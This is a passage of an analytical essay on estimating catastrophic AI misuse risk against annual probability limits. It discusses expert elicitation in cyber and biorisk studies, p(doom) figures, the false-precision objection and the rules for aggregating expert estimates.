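The averages in the first column are the panel's original numbers. We don't know which kind of attacker an attack will come from, so the real risk is one-tenth of the skilled attacker's chance plus nine-tenths of the unskilled attacker's, or about 1 in 800. That is 63 times the original estimate and well over the limit. The steps are correlated because the same people tend to succeed at all of them.

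The remedy is to ask experts for the probability of each step given success at all the earlier ones. In the invented chain, 55 percent of the attackers who get past the safeguards are skilled, so an attacker who gets that far has about a 32 percent chance of obtaining the materials, not 10 percent. When SaferAI applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack, it asked experts to assume success at the step immediately before. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is enough, since an attack needs every step. The argument works if experts take success at one step to mean that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. An expert who took the instruction literally and ignored the earlier steps would get about 1 in 1,800 for the invented chain, less than half the true risk. Using separate scenarios for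 hobbyists, criminal gangs and governments also helps, because the attackers within each scenario are more alike.

SaferAI also leaves out the connection between the chance of success and the number of people who try. Suppose a new jailbreak triples the chance of getting past the safeguards in the invented chain. The risk rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 17,000, still within the limit. If news of the jailbreak also triples the number of groups that try, the risk rises to about 1 in 5,600.

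Attackers may also have several routes to the same goal. With two independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.9^2=19$ percent, so a modeler who overlooks one nearly halves the estimate. Analysts in other fields often add a "leak" term, a small probability for routes nobody thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. Leaving it out is reasonable for a first attempt to compare risks, but a developer who wants to show that a risk is below a limit should include it, even though its size would be another guess.

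Finally, multiplying best guesses usually gives too low an answer when the ranges are lopsided. Small probabilities have more room above them than below, so an expert's mean tends to exceed the best guess. If the mean is 1.4 times the best guess at each of the five steps and the errors are independent, the mean of the product is $1.4^5\approx5.4$ times the product of the best guesses. With the same expert judgments, the estimate then rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 9,300, which exceeds the limit.

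### What the cyber studies found

SaferAI first tried the method on a single step. In the workshop that Murray and colleagues reported in March 2025, experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would successfully write and deploy malware against a large American company. The question assumed that the group had already tricked an employee into giving it access and could use all of the AI's abilities. The researchers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25 percent, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

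The experts then considered five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the task and make an estimate, five to discuss it in their group, and two and a half to revise their estimate.

The researchers invited twenty people to a two-hour workshop. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. Seven completed the workshop, and the researchers excluded two participants who had misread the question, so the published individual answers for the fourth task come from only five people.

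With the AI models of the time, the experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 percent, up from 25 percent. With a model that could solve the hardest tasks, they put it at 40 to 65 percent. These are probabilities for one step of the attack, so a rise from 25 to 35 percent would multiply the risk from the whole attack by 1.4 if nothing else changed.

Discussion changed some individual answers considerably. One participant lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75 percent to 30 percent. For the fourth task, the three remaining members of one group ended at 55 to 60 percent, while both remaining members of the other ended at 33 percent. The higher group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable AI would help them a great deal. The lower group thought that solving neatly defined puzzles has little to do with the messy work of real malware. The researchers had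 given both groups the same material, so an expert's answer depended partly on which online group they were in.

Some of this came from vague questions. The experts asked how good the company's defenses were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Some also felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed them to raise each estimate. Longer sessions and better wording might fix these problems, but I expect the disagreement about puzzles to remain, because it is about what the evidence means. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help. They recommend measuring uplift directly, by comparing people who have an AI's help with people who don't.

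SaferAI's larger study, from December 2025, covers nine complete scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by governments. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine worked on one scenario, in which criminals break into a small company, steal its data and lock its computers for ransom. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, and every estimate needed a range and reasons. The process takes weeks or months.

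For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security specialists. They compared the simulated and human panels on the ransom scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The estimated increase in total risk from AI could differ between the panels by more than a factor of ten. The comparison can't show whether either panel was accurate, because nobody knows the true values.

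In the models, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in the other two, government espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' reasoning that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the shape of the experts' ranges. Where the baseline had a long upper tail, the simulated experts often gave a narrower, more symmetric range, which lowered the mean. An estimated risk can therefore fall because of how someone filled in a range, and a reviewer who sees only the final figure couldn't tell.

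A more basic obstacle to using these results for compliance is that they are in dollars of expected damage per year. An expected loss of $100 million could mean a hundred attacks that cost $1 million each, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of one attack that costs $100 billion. These cases are very different under a risk threshold. The method could in principle give the probability of damage above a chosen amount, but the experts described their uncertainty about average damage, not how much damage varies from attack to attack. The researchers expect this to understate the total risk where rare, extreme attacks cause much of the harm, and they recommend modeling such attacks separately.

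Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They present the study as a way to compare risks and find where experts disagree, and it seems useful for that. The risk from cyberattacks is also easier to estimate than the risk from biological attacks, which have left far less data.

### Biological weapons and safeguards

For biological weapons, some available estimates are already yearly probabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The institute asked them for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when the experts were asked to assume that AI had several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top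 team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

Participants estimated the whole risk under stated conditions instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, so the result includes routes that a risk model might miss. The baseline of 0.3 percent is 30 times a limit of 1 in 10,000, so only the increase is worth comparing with the limit. The increase is 1.2 percentage points, or 120 times the limit. But this is the effect of AI in general reaching those abilities, so it doesn't show how much any one company's model would add.

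*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead uses a risk model of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. It estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. It also estimates an average of 12,000 extra deaths per year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per additional epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, though with wide uncertainty. Their agreement offers some reassurance about the arithmetic and the assumptions, but it is weaker evidence about the risk itself because the reviewers relied on much the same limited data.

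Both studies give figures far above the thresholds proposed for AI, but safeguards could change the comparison a great deal. Survey participants also considered two safeguards, one of which involved screening customers and their orders for suspicious requests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the two together brought the estimated risk back close to the baseline. A developer can't take credit for all of that reduction, because the companies that sell the materials are usually responsible for screening orders.

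SaferAI's cyber risk models assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, because people were still getting around the safeguards of even the leading AI models. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor is one of the few in the chain that a company can test, by paying skilled people to attack its safeguards.

Safety cases can also use such tests. Murray and colleagues list Clymer and colleagues' (2025) example safety case for misuse safeguards as one proposal for assigning probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combining them. They also describe a framework by Barrett and colleagues that combines evidence about threats and about how well a company's safeguards work into a single estimate of risk. Even then, experts would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model and what they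 could do with its help.

### Asking for the whole risk at once

The numbers that most people have heard are direct estimates, with no chain of steps behind them. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. They belong to a standing panel that the institute surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. To compare their answer with an annual limit, we have to spread it over the years. If the risk is the same every year, a probability $P$ over $T$ years corresponds to a yearly rate of

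$$r=1-(1-P)^{1/T}.$$

The survey took place about 4.5 years before the end of 2030, so 0.3 percent over that period averages 0.067 percent per year, or roughly 7 in 10,000. That is about seven times an annual limit of 1 in 10,000.

The panel was asked about a catastrophe, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end, or over 800 million people. The same survey asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this smaller event by 2050 at 62 percent, and the chance of the catastrophe at 2 percent. Readers who see an estimate without its definition could therefore misjudge the risk by a factor of about thirty, even if they agree with the experts about AI.

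Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in September 2026. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that he personally thinks the chance that AI kills all humans is "&gt;10% within the next decade". Spread evenly over ten years, 10 percent is about 1 percent per year. Human extinction is worse than the catastrophe the panel considered and so should be less likely, yet his yearly rate is about fifteen times the panel's.

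An even spread also misrepresents his view. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about future systems that could improve themselves. Comparing his 1 percent with this year's limit for a current model would therefore be a mistake.

The same problem shows up in a set of forecasts made by AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the median of four leading models' answers, which in September 2026 was 0.01 percent for an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months and 0.47 percent for one by the end of 2030. Spreading the longer forecast evenly gives 11 in 10,000 per year. But the forecast for the first year is only 1 in 10,000, which leaves an average of about 14 in 10,000 for each later year. A regulator who used the even spread would overstate the first year's risk elevenfold and understate the later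 years'. When risk may be rising quickly, asking about each year separately is better.

Many individual estimates can't be converted for comparison with a threshold. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several figures for "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Elon Musk has said around 20 percent, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99 percent. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, and the figures often lack a time frame. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

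The estimates below do have a stated harm and period. For comparison, a limit of 1 in 10,000 is 0.01 percent per year.

| Who | Harm | Stated probability | Yearly rate if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Over 10% of people die within five years, because of AI | 0.3% by 2030 | 0.07% |
| Same panel, if AI progress is slow | Same | 0.08% by 2030 | 0.02% |
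| Same panel, if AI progress is rapid | Same | 1% by 2030 | 0.22% |
| Same panel | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, because of AI | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| Four AI models, median | At least 10% of people die, because of AI | 0.47% by end of 2030 | 0.11% |
| Evan Hubinger | Everyone dies, because of AI | Over 10% within ten years | Over 1% |
| Biological-risk survey | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, with or without AI | 0.3% in 2028 | 0.3% |

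All of these rates are above the limit, even the one that assumes slow progress. If a government set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year on catastrophes from all AI combined, and accepted the panel's median as the measure, the risk would already exceed the limit. It would exceed it by at least as much if the limit applied to events with 1,000 or more deaths.

These estimates do not show whether a single developer complies with a limit, because neither the panel nor Hubinger estimated one developer's share of the risk. Their figures cover every company, government and user, along with systems that nobody has built yet. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each developer, a company could accept the panel's estimate of 7 in 10,000 and still comply if it contributes less than about 15 percent of the total. Nobody asked the panel how to divide the risk among developers, and market share would be a poor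 guide because the most dangerous model may be one that few people use.

A developer could instead put the direct question to its own panel, specifying its own AI model, the harm and the year. The answer would have the weaknesses of any intuitive estimate of a small probability, but it would cover routes to harm that the risk model leaves out. Suppose the risk model gives 1 in 50,000 and the same experts, asked directly, say 1 in 2,000. The modelers may have missed a route or multiplied the probabilities of correlated steps as if they were independent, or the experts may be bad at judging small probabilities. The developer should ask the experts to explain the gap, and give the reviewer both numbers and the experts' reasons.

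## Reporting a figure or a range: the false-precision objection

A panel that works through a risk model may give the developer a figure such as 1 in 50,000. One objection is that this is false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence supports. People who object may mean that the figure has too many digits, that the evidence is too thin for any single probability, however round, or that a number gives a guess an authority its source lacks. A developer can answer some of these complaints by rewriting its report, but not all of them.

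### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how a forecaster could convince a skeptic that a probability is right. One way is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. Their estimates might shift by 20 percent depending on which drivers they count as similar. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as similar cases. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

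Another way is to derive the probability from a theory, as scientists can for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, and experts' judgments differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and forecasting experts spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters said close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly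 speculation that anyone might offer. They conclude that a government can't use such numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, because it owes the public an explanation that the forecasters can't supply.

They object that these particular forecasts are unreliable, and they accept that this could change. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing against people who use high estimates to justify restrictions. They put the burden of proof on those people, so they set aside the ways in which forecasters might underestimate the risk. Under a risk threshold, the developer has the burden of proof and would like a low estimate. The lack of similar cases and of a theory undermines a low estimate as much as a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to become forecasters of AI risk,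 which would push estimates up. But a developer that chooses its own panel has a reason to choose people who don't worry much, which would probably push estimates down.

Their argument is also about extinction. The objection is weaker for an attack that kills 1,000 people, because such an attack has at least some precedents and some measurable steps.

### Too many digits

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence analysis, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance other than greater conviction. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) quote him in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and test the idea that the extra detail in a subjective probability is meaningless. If it is, rounding the probability off should do no harm.

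The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers measured each forecast's error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60 percent for an event that happens scores $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$. They then sorted the forecasts into a few equal categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and measured the error again.

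| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The table gives the average increase in error after rounding. Three categories correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which indicate little more than that the analyst thinks something is probably true. Rounding increased the best forecasters' errors by the largest percentages, partly because those errors were tiny to begin with. Education and numeracy made almost no difference to how finely a person could usefully forecast, but practice and an hour of training in probability did.

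The tournament results are good evidence that subjective probabilities can contain more information than a handful of categories can, but this evidence doesn't extend to the numbers in a risk threshold. The average superforecaster could make useful distinctions among about 11 categories, each about 9 percentage points wide, whereas 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 differ by 0.008 percentage points. People also made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and every question had a clear answer within the tournament.

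The results were also mixed at the bottom of the scale. For forecasts between 0 and 14 percent, rounding raised the average error for forecasters as a whole by 3.4 percent but slightly reduced the error on the median question. Under a different scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes severely, rounding these forecasts improved the scores of forecasters as a whole. Superforecasters still lost a good deal of accuracy when rounding moved their forecasts to about 7 percent. Their loss shows that a forecast of 1 percent beats one of 7 percent, but it is little evidence of whether anyone can distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 50,000.

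If a panel's arithmetic gives 1 in 46,900, the developer can report 1 in 50,000. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which has to estimate many risks from poor data, similarly advises experts to adjust judgments that they feel are too precise (*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, 2018).

Rounding can change the result, however. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, rounding an estimate of 1 in 5,000 to the nearest power of ten makes it appear to equal the limit when it is twice as high. Comparing the estimate with the limit before rounding is safer. If the developer passes only because its estimate is 1 in 11,000 and not 1 in 9,000, no style of reporting will help, because the judgment behind the estimate isn't precise enough to distinguish the two.

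### Words instead of numbers

A developer could avoid the charge of false precision by using words instead of numbers, but readers may misunderstand the words. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30 percent. As Friedman, Baker and their coauthors recount, the Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable and approved the invasion.

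Experts also disagree about what such words mean. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) describes asking senior scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency to put numbers on words proposed for its cancer guidelines. The highest probability that an adviser would call "not likely" varied by a factor of more than 100,000 across the group. A panel whose members all call a catastrophe "not likely" could therefore include one who puts the risk far above a limit of 1 in 10,000 and another who puts it far below.

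Official definitions of words like "remote" would reduce this problem, but the existing ones are too coarse. US intelligence guidelines define a "remote" chance as 1 to 5 percent, which is 100 to 500 times the limit.

SaferAI publishes numbers partly because they make disagreement visible. In its malware workshop, the two groups' final percentages revealed that they disagreed about hacking puzzles. If both groups had said only that AI made the attack "somewhat more likely", nobody would have noticed the disagreement.

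*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* invites AI companies that consider the risk acceptable to quantify that belief so that others can criticize it. The paper is by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit critical of AI companies and known for warning that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous. They think a company should put a number on its uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and then update it. For example, Anthropic's March 2025 policy left out the risk from highly persuasive AI because the company didn't yet understand it well enough. Collman and his coauthors would have accepted a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage as a reason for leaving it out, but not a lack of understanding.

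They also predict that the companies' beliefs would prove poorly justified once others could examine them. In their view, publishing a number gives critics something definite to dispute. This is a strong argument for requiring developers to publish estimates, but it gives a regulator no reason to believe those estimates.

### Too little evidence for any number

Rounding doesn't answer the complaint that the evidence supports no probability at all. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" and asks what a sensible estimate would even look like.

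Elicitation specialists accept part of this objection. Morgan distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. In his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warns against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to doing the science. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide to the method, says that experts can't provide knowledge that doesn't exist yet, and that neither training nor longer discussion will compensate for its absence.

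Other specialists reply that thin evidence is normal in risk analysis. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024), a paper on eliciting estimates of sea-level rise, points out that analysts of nuclear accidents and volcanoes have always worked with insufficient data and untested models. It dismisses "deep uncertainty" as a reason for withholding probabilities. On this view, an expert's probability measures the expert's own uncertainty, so there is no unknown true distribution for the expert to find. EFSA similarly holds that experts can give a probability for any well-defined question if they have some relevant evidence.

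This reply shows that experts are entitled to give a number. But it treats the number as a description of their state of mind, and a developer has to show something about the world. One panel can sincerely and coherently believe the risk is 1 in 50,000 while another, looking at the same evidence, believes it is 1 in 500. If a probability is only a report of uncertainty, neither panel has made a mistake, and the regulator still doesn't know whether to allow the release.

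How much this matters depends on which steps lack evidence. In the invented bioweapon chain, the developer can test how often skilled attackers get past the safeguards. But if nobody has a good basis for the 5 percent chance of producing a working weapon, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent, then the yearly risk is between 1 in 2.5 million and 1 in 5,000, even if the other estimates are sound. A single unsupported step is enough to leave compliance undecided, however well the developer has measured the rest.

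### Must a belief be a single number?

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may decline to assign a single probability to an event. Someone who has to name a probability of heads for a coin bent by an unknown amount will probably say 50 percent, since they have no reason to favor either side.

The philosopher James Joyce, in *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), argues that this attitude is too definite for the evidence. A standard way to reach 50 percent is to treat every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. Every number of heads from 0 to 100 is then equally likely in 100 tosses, so the person must believe that the chance of fewer than 17 heads is exactly 17 in 101, although they know almost nothing about the coin. Joyce would instead represent the person's belief as a set of probabilities, which might run from close to 0 to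 close to 1 and would narrow as they saw more tosses.

Adam Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), argues that such a person can make foolish choices. His argument uses two bets, which we can place on a single toss of the bent coin. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The person knows both offers are coming, one right after the other, and taking both guarantees a $5 profit.

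If the person has a single probability $p$ for heads, the expected winnings are

$$A: 15-25p \qquad\qquad B: 25p-10.$$

Bet A is worth taking whenever $p$ is below 0.6, and bet B whenever $p$ is above 0.4, so a person with a single value for $p$ will always take at least one. Now suppose the person instead has a set of probabilities running from 0.1 to 0.8. Each bet looks good on some of these values and bad on others, so refusing either one seems permissible. But someone who refuses both has turned down a guaranteed $5. Defenders of sets can add rules that forbid this, such as requiring the person to evaluate the two bets together. Elga argues that none of the available rules is satisfactory.

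Neither philosopher's view lets the developer prove that the risk is below the limit. On Joyce's view, the panel should report a set of probabilities, which may include values on both sides of the limit. Elga's view implies that the regulator should act as if it had one probability, but his argument is about keeping choices consistent and provides no evidence about viruses or AI models. A regulator who settled on 1 in 1,000 and one who settled on 1 in 1,000,000 could both meet his consistency requirement.

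In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief, Lohn (2026) offers a way to show how much of an estimate comes from ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. If you assume that the other three sides are similar, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, so what Lohn calls the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Two sides are blank, which leaves four that could have a star, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the sides you haven't seen.

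Lohn would have experts divide their confidence among catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. An estimate of 1 in 50,000 fits very different answers:

| | Expert who claims full knowledge | Expert who claims 90% ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in catastrophe | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | 99.998% | 9.9998% |
| Ignorance | 0% | 90% |
| Probability, ignoring the ignorance | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
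| Plausibility of catastrophe | 0.002% | About 90% |

Both experts would write 1 in 50,000 on a form that asked only for a probability. The first claims to have evidence that rules out nearly every way a catastrophe could happen. The second is extrapolating from very little evidence against a catastrophe. Under a rule that makes the developer prove safety, this difference should matter a great deal. The method still involves guesswork, since the experts also have to judge how ignorant they are, but it has them report their ignorance directly.

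### Borrowed authority

In September 2026 the authority of such numbers became a public controversy. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." The post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent in a post supporting Coxon.

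Several writers object to the number itself. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a stated probability implies both expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists forecasting Covid had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, but nobody has anything similar for extinction by AI. Wright (2026) makes the same complaint in his title, *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. Shendruk (2026) says in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the 10 percent sounds scientific, as if Hubinger knew something the rest of us don't.

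Shendruk's article also shows how easily the details needed to interpret a number can get lost. She quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, which would more than double the yearly risk for the same probability.

A common defense is that a probability only expresses how sure the speaker is. Axios explains that people inside an AI company may use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that this defense fails to account for how the audience understands the number. Most people see probabilities in weather forecasts, surgery odds and polls, so they assume that an expert's number came from a well-understood procedure. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05 percent chance of losing everything would be angry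 to learn that the adviser had guessed.

Valentine suggests that researchers should say there are no good models and that experts disagree on basic assumptions before giving their number. He admits that these caveats usually disappear when someone quotes the number out of context. A regulator is in a better position than a newspaper reader, because it can refuse an estimate that comes without the experts' names, reasons and individual answers. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasts to come with a clear explanation of the process and evidence.

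Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested how national security professionals respond to numerical probabilities. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who received words. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters. For a risk threshold, this suggests that overconfidence in the panel producing the estimate is a bigger concern than recklessness in the official reading it.

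Unlike the number in Hubinger's post, a developer's panel estimate does come from a procedure, but readers may still trust it too much. A weather forecaster's procedure has produced thousands of forecasts that people could check against the weather, while a panel following the IDEA protocol has no record on AI catastrophes. It is accurate to write that "seven experts, questioned in two rounds, gave a median of 1 in 50,000," but misleading to describe the same work by writing that "analysis shows that the risk is 1 in 50,000."

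### What a range can and can't fix

The usual remedy for false precision is a range. Suppose the panel says that the yearly risk is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is inside that range, so the panel has candidly told the regulator that it doesn't know whether the developer complies.

The range also leaves open how likely the values inside it are. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, the limit is in the middle of the range. If the panel's confidence is spread evenly on that scale, there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is below the limit. If it is spread evenly over the probabilities themselves, the chance is only 1 percent, because 99 percent of the interval lies above the limit. An expert who gives only two endpoints hasn't chosen between these two distributions. The regulator would need a rule for choosing a number from the range, and different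 rules could put that number on opposite sides of the limit.

A combined range can also hide whether the experts are individually uncertain or disagree with each other. A range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 could mean that every expert thinks the risk could be anywhere in that range, or that half are confident it is 1 in 1,000,000 and the other half are confident it is 1 in 100. In the first case, the panel needs more evidence. In the second, at least half of the experts are badly wrong, and the developer should find out what they disagree about. The report should therefore include each expert's own range.

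The endpoints of a range come from the same experts as the single figure, and the experts have no better way to measure them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put his own p(doom) between 10 and 25 percent, according to Wright. That range implies that 30 percent is too high, which also needs evidence, even though a range sounds more modest than a single figure. At the small probabilities used in risk thresholds, someone who can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 is unlikely to know whether a range should stop at 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. Putting a range around each endpoint doesn't help, because the new ranges have endpoints that need evidence too.

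The upper end of a range matters most for compliance. Suppose a developer reports a range of 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 12,000, all of it below the limit. The range is wide and looks cautious, but the claim that the risk can't exceed 1 in 12,000 is as exact as any point estimate, and a small error would make it wrong. If the range ended at 1 in 200,000, the experts could be wrong about the upper end by a factor of ten and the developer would still comply.

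EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) lets experts give bounds on a probability instead of a single value. An expert could then say only that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, which is the claim the developer needs, without inventing a lower bound. The expert would still need the same evidence for the upper bound.

Some risks may be too uncertain for a useful range. Where the estimates have "unacceptably large error bars", Caputo and colleagues would use the scenarios described earlier instead. Regulators can still ask for numerical estimates of a scenario's consequences. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Knowing how much a disaster would cost helps with planning and insurance,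 but it doesn't show whether the disaster's yearly probability is below a limit.

Of the three complaints, only the one about thin evidence is enough by itself to defeat a proof of compliance. A developer can answer the other two by removing surplus digits and describing honestly where its number came from, and neither change makes the case for compliance stronger or weaker. But if the experts can't give reasons for ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000, the developer hasn't shown that the risk is within that limit, whether it reports 1 in 50,000, a range or the word "unlikely".

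## Choosing which number to compare with the threshold

A threshold of 1 in 10,000 is a single number, but a panel of five experts gives five estimates, each of which may be a range. Someone has to combine these into one figure to compare with the threshold. When the probabilities are very small, the usual methods of combining them can give results that differ by a factor of fifty or more, so the same estimates can fall below the threshold under one method and above it under another.

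### Combining five experts

Suppose five experts estimate the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe, and answer 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000, 3 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The rule for combining such answers is known as aggregation. The median is the middle answer. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by five:

$$\frac{0.000001+0.00001+0.00003+0.0001+0.01}{5}\approx0.002.$$

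The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product:

$$\left(0.000001\times0.00001\times0.00003\times0.0001\times0.01\right)^{1/5}\approx0.00005.$$

| Rule | Combined estimate | Against a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 33,000 | Passes |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 20,000 | Passes |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 490 | Fails, at twenty times the limit |

The estimate of 1 in 100 accounts for almost 99 percent of the arithmetic mean. The mean of the other four estimates is 1 in 28,000, which is below the threshold.

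The choice of average hardly matters for larger probabilities. In SaferAI's malware workshop, one group of experts ended at about 33 percent and the other at up to 60 percent. The arithmetic mean is 46.5 percent and the geometric mean is 44.5 percent. The averages differ much more for the invented panel because its answers span four powers of ten.

Comparing the median with the threshold is like taking a majority vote, because with an odd number of experts, the median is below the threshold exactly when more than half of the estimates are. One person who misreads the question, or who exaggerates to block a release, has little effect on the median. But a well-informed minority also has little effect. If three experts say 1 in 33,000, two say 1 in 100, and the threshold is between those values, the median is below the threshold, and it would still be below if those two said 1 in 2.

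The geometric mean suits a panel whose members are all estimating the same quantity, with each about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. These errors tend to cancel when we multiply the answers and take the root. But a single very low answer can greatly reduce the result, and an answer of zero makes it zero. If four experts say 1 in 1,000 and the fifth says 1 in a billion, the geometric mean is about 1 in 16,000 and the developer passes, although four of its five experts put the risk at ten times the limit.

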